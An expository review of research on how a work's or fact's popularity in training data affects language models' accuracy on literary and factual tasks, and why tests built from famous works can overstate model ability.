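Google result counts are a crude measure of an author's popularity, since an obscure poet may share a name with a celebrity. The researchers therefore also counted the names in Dolma, an open corpus for training language models. The two counts agreed well, with Pearson correlations of 0.85 and 0.77 for the two sets. This is good evidence that models attribute quotations better when the author's name is common in text like their training data, but it covers only quotations that someone thought worth collecting, which are easier to recognise than a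 random sentence from the same writer.

The study mainly aimed to compare groups of equally famous authors. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were still about ten percentage points more accurate on quotations by white men than on those by white women, Black men or Black women. In a subset of 3,188 quotations, the number of web pages that contained both the quotation and its author's name was about the same for all four groups. Fame, as measured through Google, therefore doesn't fully explain the gap. The models may guess white men when unsure, or they may remember the other authors less well, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

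Models also left out authors they could name when asked directly. When Berman and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to briefly summarise a quotation's context instead of identifying its author, its accuracy in naming the author fell from 26.7% to 13.0%. It gave no name for 47% of quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women. A scholar who asks for background on a passage could therefore learn less about some writers even when the model has the information.

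### When the answer is on the page

Some tasks supply everything that a careful reader would need, and there the advantage of famous works is smaller or absent.

A reader can identify a sestina, famous or not, by checking that the same six words end the lines of every stanza. In *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, Walsh, Preus and Antoniak (2024) asked models to name the form of more than 4,100 poems. They compared accuracy on poems from two major poetry websites and common training corpora with accuracy on poems from printed books that had little or no presence online. They found no major difference, even though GPT-4 had memorised many of the poems, and call the effect of memorisation inconclusive.

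That comparison mostly covers fixed forms such as sonnets, limericks and villanelles, which follow rules that are visible in the text. They account for all but 12 of the 323 poems from printed books. Models struggled more with forms that depend on subject, such as the elegy, but only ten of the poems from the books were in such forms. Memorisation, if it helps at all, is more likely to help with forms that can't be recognised from a poem's layout.

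*Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for novels. The researchers gave chapters from 28 novels and a list of characters to Llama 3 8B and asked it who spoke each line of dialogue. It correctly identified the speaker of 90.6% of the lines in 22 of the novels and 88.5% in the other six. To test for memorisation, the researchers replaced a speaker's name with one that appears nowhere in the book. If the model answered with the original name, it was relying on memory, and if it gave the new name, it was using the passage.

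The model's overall accuracy on a novel did not correlate significantly with how much of that novel it had memorised, as measured by this test or by name cloze. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five most and five least memorised novels. The model scored 97.9% on a novel published after its training data ended.

This is the best evidence that a model can do well on a literary task without knowing the book, but it comes from a small model that had memorised little. Llama 3 8B averaged 4% accuracy on name cloze for these novels and scored zero on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where GPT-4 scored 42%. A model that knows the novels better might rely on memory more. The recent novel also seems to have been easy, since an older program built for the task scored 98.5% on it. Memorisation was also modestly linked to accuracy on lines where the narrator names the speaker, although these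 should need memory least.

When the text gives fewer clues, models rely much more on recall. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) gave models six existing tests about characters in television series, films and novels, then repeated the tests with the characters' names changed to ones from a different culture. For example, "Sheldon" and "Amy" became "Jie Zhang" and "Xiaoling Wang".

| Task | GPT-4o, original names | GPT-4o, new names | Llama 3.3 70B, original names | Llama 3.3 70B, new names |
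|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing who speaks in a television scene | 78.2 | 32.0 | 61.4 | 31.9 |
| Finding characters' roles in a crime series | 50.1 | 32.9 | 48.3 | 34.7 |
| Summarising a television episode | 37.5 | 28.7 | 40.1 | 25.9 |
| Matching words such as "his" to characters in films | 58.3 | 49.6 | 56.7 | 48.3 |
| Answering questions about *Friends* | 44.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 | 42.9 |
| Judging personality in novels | 56.0 | 52.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 |

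The tests use different scoring methods, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. GPT-4o lost 46 points on guessing speakers but only 4 on judging personality. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that questions about who did or said something rely on recall more than questions about motives and character. Llama 3.3's results fit this conclusion less well, since it lost 16 points on personality, more than on any other task except guessing speakers.

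New names could make a scene harder to follow for reasons unrelated to memory, so the researchers had three volunteers answer questions with both sets of names. The volunteers' accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, so the size of the models' losses is good evidence that they had been using what they knew about these shows and books. All the sources were popular, though, so the experiment measures how much recall helps with famous stories and is only weak evidence of how models would handle obscure ones.

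### Summarising from memory and from the text

Models can also summarise a whole plot from memory. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models for detailed summaries of well-known books, given only the title and author. The same models then scored every summary from 1 to 10 against one from SparkNotes, a study-guide site. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, which on this scale means a summary has most of the major plot points but lacks important details. *Pride and Prejudice* had the highest average, at 7.46.

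These scores aren't evidence that the models had memorised the novels. Coronado-Blázquez chose famous books partly because the training text would include other people's summaries of them, and those may have included the SparkNotes ones. The scores showed no pattern by period, genre or length. Because the sample contained only famous books, the study couldn't test whether scores are lower for less popular ones.

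Fu and colleagues chose their 25 classics from the out-of-copyright books in that study. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five summaries of every book from memory and five from the full text. For the full-text summaries, the prompt omitted the title and author and prohibited the use of prior knowledge. Each model then judged every memory summary against every full-text summary, for 25 comparisons per book. A book's score ranges from −25, if the full-text summaries won every comparison, to 25, if the memory summaries did.

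The average across all 25 books was negative for every combination of writer and judge, and many individual books scored below −20. Even for novels that models know about as well as any, having the text usually produced a fuller summary. A few books went the other way:

| Book | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Ulysses* | Memory won in most combinations, though the scores varied widely | The experimental narrative is hard to follow from the text |
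| *The Count of Monte Cristo* | Memory scored above 20 in some combinations | At nearly half a million words, it is long enough for a model to lose track of the middle |
| *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet* | Memory scored 19 to 25 when Gemini was the writer, but −3 to −25 when GPT-4.1 was | Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete |

The reasons are mostly suggestions by Fu and colleagues, who did not test them separately. These exceptions matter for anyone who uses a famous book to check whether a model can summarise long texts. A model that is bad at reading half a million words can still summarise *Monte Cristo* well, because it has learned from a great deal of writing about the plot. The model may use that knowledge even when told to ignore it, so the full-text summaries of these classics may also rely partly on memory.

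The judges saw only the two summaries, without the book, and were asked which was more complete, so an invented scene could count in a summary's favour. GPT-4.1 also favoured memory summaries more than Gemini did, whichever model had written them. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries of the four exceptional books and generally agreed with the judges, but they did not do this for the other 21 books.

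All 25 books are classics, mostly Western ones, and Fu and colleagues warn that the results may differ for other books. If hardly anyone has written about a novel, a model would have little to draw on when summarising it from memory, so a summary written from the full text should be much better. Comparing full-text summaries of such novels with those of classics like *Jane Eyre* would show how much of a model's apparent reading of the classics is recall. This comparison would need obscure novels that match the classics in length and difficulty, and judges who have read them.

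## Questions about well-known and little-known facts

When a model summarises a classic from memory, it relies mostly on facts that other people have written about the book. Researchers can measure the effect of frequency more directly for facts than for novels, because a trivia question has one short answer and software can search a public training corpus for documents that could have taught a model that answer. Three studies from 2022 established the effect on models that are now long out of date, and more recent work has tested it on current ones.

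### Counting the documents behind an answer

A model is most likely to learn that Dante was born in Florence from documents that mention both Dante and Florence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that named both the subject and the answer of each question in two standard question sets. To find them, they ran software that recognises people, places and other named things over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile and C4. This took about three weeks.

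The counts of relevant documents are rough. In a check of one document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something related. Accuracy still rose with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The same document had to mention both names, since among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them did not predict accuracy.

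Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues measured how accurately people answered the same questions when given the background text. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, whereas the models were least accurate on these.

To test causation, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had only a few. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, which made the second model slightly worse in general, so a small part of the drop may not be due to the missing facts.

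*Hubble* is the nearest equivalent for books, but it inserted passages instead of deleting them. For facts, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) has since found the link between frequency and recall in another model family, OLMo, across many languages and from early in training.

### PopQA and Wikipedia page views

Counting documents requires access to the training corpus, which most companies don't publish. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, instead measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, by filling templates such as "Who was the director of …?" with entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The subjects range from famous to obscure. Two examples in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) are "What is the capital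 of India?", with a page-view score of about 1.3 million, and "In what country is Valea Seacă River?", with a score of 2.

Larger models did better mainly on questions about well-known subjects. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly and GPT-Neo 20B answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 answered 19%, GPT-Neo 20B 16% and a 6-billion-parameter model 15%.

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. A model can infer from the name Valea Seacă that the river is in Romania, even if the river never appeared in its training data. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and showed no trend with popularity, while accuracy on questions about film directors, which are harder to guess, rose clearly with popularity.

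### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Frequency can also affect tasks that appear to need reasoning. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile and then gave arithmetic problems to three models trained on it. A model that had learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. The largest model, GPT-J, was more than 20 percentage points more accurate with 24, the more common number.

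Given two worked examples, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the least common tenth. It got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. When it converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end, the gap was around 40 points with two worked examples but disappeared with eight.

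Common numbers may also be easier to multiply, as round numbers such as 10 and 20 are. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and, unlike Kandpal's team, did not retrain a model. Even the rarest numbers they studied appeared millions of times in the training data, so the models did not lack examples of them.

Later research suggests a more specific cause of arithmetic errors. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that how precisely a model represents numbers internally explains a large part of its errors in simple sums. A 2026 review, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, still lists the shortage of long and unusual numbers in training text as one cause. Today's leading models multiply two-digit numbers easily, so the 2022 gaps are evidence only about small, early models.

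### What larger models have gained

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but slowly. They estimated that matching human accuracy would take one quadrillion parameters according to their introduction, or one quintillion, a thousand times more, according to a later section. Mallen and colleagues saw almost no gain from larger models on questions about the least popular subjects. They suspected that earlier studies had found larger gains because standard question sets favour popular subjects.

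More recent evidence supports a slow, steady gain as models grow. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among the 93 open models whose size is public, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models knew hardly any more than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, models of a given size improved by about two points a month. Better training can therefore improve a small model's reasoning, but it doesn't seem to let the model store more facts.

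Leading models now answer nearly all the questions at Li's easiest levels but still miss many about rarer facts. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions at the sixth level. At the seventh, the best models answered between 22% and 28%, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them, so some of the drop from one level to the next results from how the levels were defined. As a separate check, page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly, across 78 questions.

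*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for scholarly references. Across 16 models, model size and the frequency of a topic in training data together explained 60% of the variation in how accurately the models recalled references.

Smaller open models still don't know most little-known facts. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, took 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open models about each one eight times, in Arabic and in English. They counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. Even among the most-viewed tenth, no model's share of unknown facts was below 58%. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 knew only 12.9% of the facts in Arabic, though this was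 nearly double the 6.5% that the 12-billion-parameter version knew.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing from a model's weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in four differently worded questions. Two of the four reversed the direction of the question. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reversed one which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

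GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro's results show how the gap between the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages depends on the test:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 points |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

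"Thinking" means the model writes intermediate text before it answers. It helped most with rare facts, even though none of the questions required several steps of reasoning.

The storage test is easier to pass than the recall test, because a model needed to succeed on only one of two storage prompts but on all four recall questions. The overall difference between storage and recall therefore partly reflects how the tests define them. This matters less for the comparison between rare and popular facts, because the tests were the same for both. The article's text might also help a model guess, although the researchers chose facts they judged hard to guess.

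These results seem to conflict with those from Arabic Wikipedia, but the models and facts differ. Calderon's team found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had not stored 85% of the facts they tested, while the 27-billion-parameter version had not stored 23%, so small models do lack many facts. The facts Calderon's team tested also came from relatively prominent pages. Thinking helped little on the Arabic facts, raising Gemma 4 12B's accuracy in Arabic from 8.5% to 11.9%, which makes sense if the model had never stored most of them.

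Similarly, Llama reproduced more than the famous lines of *Beloved* only when given long prompts. In both cases, a model seems to need more context to retrieve what appeared less often in its training data.

### Wrong answers and refusals

When a model doesn't know a fact, it can make up an answer or admit that it doesn't know. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), failures on rare facts often take the form of fluent false statements. Li's results show that this now depends heavily on the developer. The figures below are the share of failures on his three hardest levels that were wrong answers rather than refusals:

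| Models | Share of failures that were wrong answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% |
| Google's smaller Gemma models | 89–97% |
| Anthropic's Claude models, on average | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 3–4% |

Refusals can also hide what a model knows. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at the fifth level, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused only 15%. The newer model's overall score was 21.5 points lower, probably because it was more cautious rather than less knowledgeable. A model that declines whenever it is unsure will seem to know fewer rare facts than one that guesses, because some of the guesses will be right.

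A model's refusal rate can also vary by language. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered "I don't know" or something similar for 51.5% of the facts it didn't know in Arabic, but only 5.0% of those it didn't know in English.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) compared how much models know about entities of different popularity, with popularity measured by the number of Wikidata statements about each entity. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of known facts that it supplied, rose from 24% for the least popular group to 39% for the most popular. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, stayed between 75% and 79%, so it mostly said less about obscure entities and was not much less accurate about them. DeepSeek V3.2 had lower recall on obscure entities and also lower precision, at 51% for the least popular group and 63% for the most popular.

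### Looking up the answer

A model that can't recall a fact may still find it in a document. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained each answer, the models became most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, as people were. Finding the right paragraph is difficult. Mallen and colleagues had search software add one Wikipedia paragraph to each PopQA question, which raised GPT-3's accuracy by seven percentage points. The added text corrected 17% of all answers but made another 10% wrong, mostly when the software found a paragraph without the answer. Searching only for questions about less popular subjects worked better, and the best version of this approach reached 46.5% accuracy.

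Search tools could greatly improve accuracy on rare facts. In a simulation by Aijaz and colleagues, a perfect search tool raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on the Arabic questions from 8.5% to 87.3%. They did not test a real search tool, so this is an upper limit.

Real search systems are also worse at finding rare things. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that looks up answers to questions about images. It was right 74.3% of the time on subjects with more than 10,000 Wikipedia views a month and 41.2% of the time on those with fewer than 100. In 26% of the failures the researchers examined, the subject was missing from the collection the system searched. According to *With Argus Eyes* (2026), another cause is that search programs that match text by meaning work best on names that were common in their training text. Search reduces the gap between common and rare facts but doesn't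 remove it. None of these experiments tested the web search built into today's leading chatbots, which can open several pages and search again.

### Why a fact is not like a page of a novel

Learning facts is only partly like memorising books. To memorise Lady Catherine's speech, a model needs copies of Austen's wording, or something very close to it. But it can learn that *Pride and Prejudice* appeared in 1813 from an encyclopedia, a library catalogue or a student essay, all of which word it differently. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if the training text had stated it in several different ways.

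This affects which measure of popularity is appropriate. The number of exact matches online is a reasonable guide to whether a model has memorised a novel's wording, but it misses most of what people have written about the novel. Page views don't count copies of the text, but they are a better guide to whether a model knows facts about the novel.

Some facts about a subject are also better known than others. Among the most prominent subjects in Li's study, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. Many pages name a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. A model may likewise have memorised Okonkwo's name from thousands of pages about *Things Fall Apart* but not a minor character's.

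Search can supply a missing fact only if a web page contains it. Probably no page records how much time passes in a given scene of a little-known novel, so a model asked about this has to work from the passage itself.

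## Are popular works poor tests of general ability?

Chang and colleagues found that GPT models do better on books that are popular on the web, and concluded that "popular texts are likely not good barometers of model performance". Well-known novels are convenient for trying out a model because readers can easily check its answers, but Chang and colleagues consider it risky to predict how a model will handle other books from how it handles *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, *Harry Potter* or *Pride and Prejudice*.

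A test made of famous works overstates how well a model will do in practice if models know those works unusually well, if this knowledge raises their scores on tasks involving those works, and if most of the works that researchers want to study are not famous.

The claim that models learn famous works unusually well has the most support, but fame among readers is only a proxy for how often a work appears in a model's training data. When Wei and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of copies of popular and unpopular books, the models memorised both about equally well. Ma and colleagues found no link between popularity and memorisation among books that Project Gutenberg added after Llama's training data ended. Similarly, a model that finished training last year will not have learned a prize-winning novel published last month. The argument therefore applies to works that are common in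 a particular model's training data, which are usually, but not always, the famous ones.

### How the mix of books changes a score

GPT-4's errors in dating novels show how much the choice of test books can matter. It missed the publication year by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. Suppose a scholar builds a test in which 80% of the books are famous. The expected average error is:

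0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 14.5 ≈ 3.4 years

The scholar then uses GPT-4 on a library's collection, where only 5% of the books are famous:

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 14.5 ≈ 13.8 years

The same model makes an error four times as large on the same task. The test result is also a poor guide to GPT-4's accuracy on either kind of book, because the model would date most of the famous novels to within a year or so and miss the others by more than a decade on average.

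This calculation assumes that GPT-4's average error on books outside the famous group is the same as on the least-known tenth. That is probably too pessimistic, because GPT-4's errors tended to shrink as its name cloze accuracy rose, so its errors on books in the middle should fall between the extremes. The last column below instead assumes an average error of 7 years on all books outside the famous group, a figure chosen only for illustration.

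| Share of famous books | Average error if other books are off by 14.5 years | Average error if other books are off by 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 7.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 5% | 13.8 years | 6.7 years |

Under the milder assumption, all the errors are smaller, but the error on the collection is still 3.5 times the error on the test. The 14.5 years is uncertain, and across its confidence interval, the first estimate for the collection would range from about 9 to 20 years.

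### Leaked answers and familiar works

A test can mislead because the model trained on its answers or on the works its questions are about. These two kinds of contamination have different effects and need different remedies. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) calls the first annotation contamination and the second raw text contamination. It also describes guideline contamination, in which the model has trained on the instructions that human annotators followed.

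Suppose a scholar publishes 500 passages from novels, each with an estimate of how much time passes in it. A model trained on that dataset may memorise the estimates, whereas a model trained only on the novels has seen the text but still has to make the estimates itself. Sainz and colleagues consider an experiment completely invalid if the model was trained on the answers to the test questions.

OpenAI's developers ran into both problems with GPT-3. They tried to delete runs of 13 words from its training corpus that also appeared in their tests, but a software bug left parts of several tests in the corpus. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the technical paper on GPT-3, the matching documents for one set of questions contained only the passages the questions were about, not the questions or answers.

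Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, measured how much each kind of contamination helps. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on part of the Pile with either no test material added, the test passages added, or the passages added along with their questions and correct answers.

| Added to the training corpus | Answering questions about a passage | Summarising news | Judging sentiment |
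|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 24.8 | 48.3 |
| Passages only | 9.8 | 26.8 | 54.9 |
| Passages, questions and answers | 11.5 | 28.8 | 51.0 |

Scores run from 0 to 100, but the scales differ between columns. On the first two tasks, the passages alone helped a little and the answers helped more. The sentiment task showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it depends mainly on understanding the passage. These models had only 124 million parameters and did badly on every task. Their 48% on sentiment, a choice between positive and negative, is no better than guessing. The same pattern on the first two tasks is plausible for larger models, but the amounts may be very different.

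Familiar works remain a problem even after leaked answers are removed. A developer could delete every copy of a published book-dating test from the training data, and the model would still have trained on *Pride and Prejudice* and on catalogue pages that date it to 1813. The answer to a question about a public fact is usually in the corpus whether or not the test is. Chang and colleagues write that "mere familiarity" is enough to contaminate test data. They recommend models with open training data, so that scholars can look up which works a model trained on. They also accept that openness would not close the gap between popular and obscure books, since open models learn from the same web.

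Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions under which a test score predicts performance on new material. The test data must be independent of the model, and the test items must be a large enough random sample of the material in question. Leaked answers violate the independence condition. A test made only of classics would fail the sampling condition even if nobody had ever published its questions.

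This suggests that familiar works make a test misleading mainly when it has too many of them. If a scholar draws test books at random from the collection to be studied, the model will know about the same proportion of them as of the whole collection, so its average error on the test would be a fair estimate of its average error on the collection.

### Does knowing a work raise the score?

Overlap between a test and the training corpus does not always raise a model's score. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on those models, estimates how much higher they scored on test questions that resembled text in their training corpus. About 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, overlapped with the corpus, but this had almost no effect on the score. On PiQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense, both the overlap and the estimated gain were high.

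The result for Natural Questions is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. Jiang and colleagues criticise the use of shared runs of words to find contamination, since texts with different meanings can share them and the method can miss paraphrases. The method also compares questions within one test, so if the questions without overlap cover equally familiar subjects, the comparison can't show how much familiarity helps.

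An experiment on computer code isolates the effect better. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real bugs reported in widely used open-source projects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering and rewriting code, and rewording the bug reports, without changing what the programs do. The success rates of four recent models then fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, with renaming causing the largest drop.

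Chen and colleagues also disguised problems that were newer than the models. Success rates on these held up, although the models needed more steps. The disguise therefore did not make the problems much harder in themselves, so most of the drop on the older ones must have come from losing familiar cues. In a separate check, though, the models could recall details of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18% of the problems, so the drop reflects leaked answers as well as familiarity with the projects.

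In literature, how much a work's fame inflates a model's score depends on the question. Chang and colleagues see the greatest risk in tasks whose answers are facts about a work, such as its date, author or genre. The evidence supports them on dates and authors, where models did far better on familiar works or writers. Scores on genre seem less affected, because a model that could name almost none of the authors still identified many of the genres.

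The argument is weaker for tasks where the passage contains most of what a reader needs. GPT-4 showed no clear advantage on famous novels when estimating how much time passes in a scene. Llama 3 8B identified speakers about as well in the novels it had memorised least as in those it had memorised most.

Familiarity can still affect judgements of this kind. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, tested whether models detect hostility behind polite speech in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving within "just a handful of days". Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the congratulation implies that the child is not his. The models received the scene, the cast and the line, and answered multiple-choice questions about what the speaker meant and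 how the listeners took it.

When the researchers changed the characters' names throughout, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to 58.2%. The dialogue and relationships stayed the same, so the model had probably been using what it knew about the drama. The fall may overstate this effect, since changed names might make a scene harder to follow for other reasons. A famous source may add several points to a model's score when it judges a passage in front of it, but this is far less than the difference between dating a novel to within a year and missing by more than a decade.

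Famous books may also be easier for reasons other than memorisation. They may use more standard language, come from a period or genre with more obvious clues, or exist as cleaner digital text. In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) illustrates how much the material alone can matter by training a simple word-counting program to sort documents by subject in three collections. On new documents from the same collection, it scored 0.88 out of 1 for texts written by AI models, 0.56 for library catalogue records and 0.51 for passages from Project Gutenberg. The program starts with no knowledge of any text, so memorising famous works cannot explain the differences.

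If famous novels are simply easier to read, a test made of them still overstates how a model will do on other books, but memorisation would not be the reason. A model that had never trained on these novels would also do better on them, and disguising the names would make little difference. Easier prose is not enough to explain GPT-4's near-exact dates for famous novels.

### When people ask about famous works

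Knowing *Pride and Prejudice* well is a useful ability. A student who asks a chatbot about a set text wants a correct answer, whether the model worked it out from the page or remembered it from study guides. Set texts are therefore a good test for someone choosing a chatbot for a school.

This objection fits Freiesleben and Zezulka's view that validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, not to the test itself. A high score on the classics can support the conclusion that a model is good on the classics, but the conclusion that GPT-4 can date novels in general needs further evidence about novels that few people read.

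A single score can't serve every group of users, because the average error each group sees depends on the share of its questions that are about famous works, not on those works' share of all books. If half the questions put to GPT-4 were about famous novels, its average dating error by the first estimate above would be 7.6 years, not 13.8. Scholars who measure change across hundreds or thousands of novels are likely to be much nearer the 5% case, because few of those novels still have many readers.

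Fine-tuning can also change which works a model handles well. When Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, it got worse at recognising Dickens and better at recognising Marie Corelli. A scholar planning to fine-tune a model would therefore learn little from the original's performance on famous authors. But fame still matters after fine-tuning, because the tuned model seemed to rely partly on what it had memorised about popular authors.

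### Misleading comparisons between models

Researchers often use tests to choose between models, and famous works in a test can also mislead them. Sainz and colleagues point out that people may prefer a contaminated model to a better one because contamination inflated its score. Famous works can have the same effect even when no answers have leaked.

Suppose two models are equally good at dating a novel from its language. Both miss by 14.5 years on books they don't know and by 0.6 years on books they do, but model A knows all the famous books in the 80% test above and model B knows half of them.

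| Model | Average error on the test | Average error on the collection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 years | 13.8 years |
| B | 8.9 years | 14.2 years |

On the test, model A looks more than twice as accurate as model B. On the collection, where A knows 5% of the books and B knows 2.5%, the two differ by less than half a year. Real models differ this much in what they have memorised, as Cooper and colleagues found with *The Alchemist*.

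The name-changing experiments show that one model's lead over another can depend on familiarity with the work. In Jiang and Ferraro's tests, GPT-4o was 17 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at guessing who was speaking in television scenes with the original names, but both scored about 32% with new names. On questions about personality in novels, Llama was 6 points ahead with the original names and 6 points behind with the new ones.

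Kang and colleagues found a similar reversal. They trained a small 8-billion-parameter model on expert readings of scenes from the drama. With the original names it scored 63.4%, behind Qwen3.8-Max at 67.9%. With new names it scored 64.1%, while Qwen fell to 58.2%. The small model had been trained on the same drama and the same kinds of question, so its lead might disappear on another story, and the result doesn't show that it understands people better in general.

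There is good evidence, however, that models' rankings hold even when their scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss how other researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a test of how well software labels photographs, with new pictures. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their order stayed the same. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports that changing the mix of questions in two language tests affected models' scores more than their order.

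Bommarito's results are the most relevant to books. He ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Their ranking on Project Gutenberg passages had a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on newly generated documents, which none of them could have trained on. If some models had gained much from knowing the Gutenberg books, the rankings should have agreed less.

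These results are reassuring about large differences between models, but they don't cover chatbots, which matter most here. Embedding models are small, with at most 596 million parameters in Bommarito's study, and probably memorise little. ImageNet models typically learned from one shared set of pictures, whereas chatbots learn from different corpora that their developers rarely publish, so a famous text may give one chatbot a large advantage and another almost none.

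In the dating experiment, GPT-4 beat ChatGPT on both the best-known and the least-known books, so a test made only of classics would have identified the better model. But it would have exaggerated GPT-4's lead, because GPT-4's error was less than a fifth of ChatGPT's on the best-known books and about half of ChatGPT's on the least-known.

### Literature that is seldom quoted online

A test made of famous works is probably least informative about how a model handles literature that few people quote on the web. Chang and colleagues ask whose stories shape what a model knows, but say they can only speculate about how this affects the rest of its behaviour.

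Recall was uneven even among the well-known novels that Srivastava and colleagues tested. Models did very well on *Alice* and *Of Mice and Men* but scored close to zero on some less prominent titles. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in cultural knowledge. Models rank American holidays by popularity accurately but do much worse with events in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. They also confuse the histories of different Indigenous peoples and apply Western norms where they don't fit.

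Such mistakes could affect judgements about a passage as well as factual answers. A reader who doesn't know a society's customs may miss an insult or misjudge how serious a promise is, even with the whole scene on the page. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), on using models to imitate how literature is produced, similarly warns that its method becomes less reliable for earlier periods, non-Western literature and minority languages. Its experiments used contemporary English-language fiction, where training data are richest.

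Researchers have tested this much less in the tasks scholars care about. Chang and colleagues reported how well GPT-4 knew novels by Black authors and novels from outside the United States and Britain, but not how accurately it dated them or judged story time in them. A low name cloze score means the model can't fall back on memory, but it doesn't prove that the model reads the passage badly. Jiang and Ferraro suggest that their mostly popular Western sources may have exaggerated the effect of recall.

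Uneven familiarity could also distort comparisons between literatures. Suppose a scholar uses GPT-4 to estimate the dates of British and Nigerian novels from their language, and finds that the Nigerian ones seem old-fashioned for their time. Their prose might differ in this way, but GPT-4 might also have recalled the real dates of many of the British novels while guessing the dates of most of the Nigerian ones. A test using *Jane Eyre* and *Things Fall Apart* would not reveal the problem, because GPT-4 can recall the dates of both.

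## Building tests that popularity does not distort

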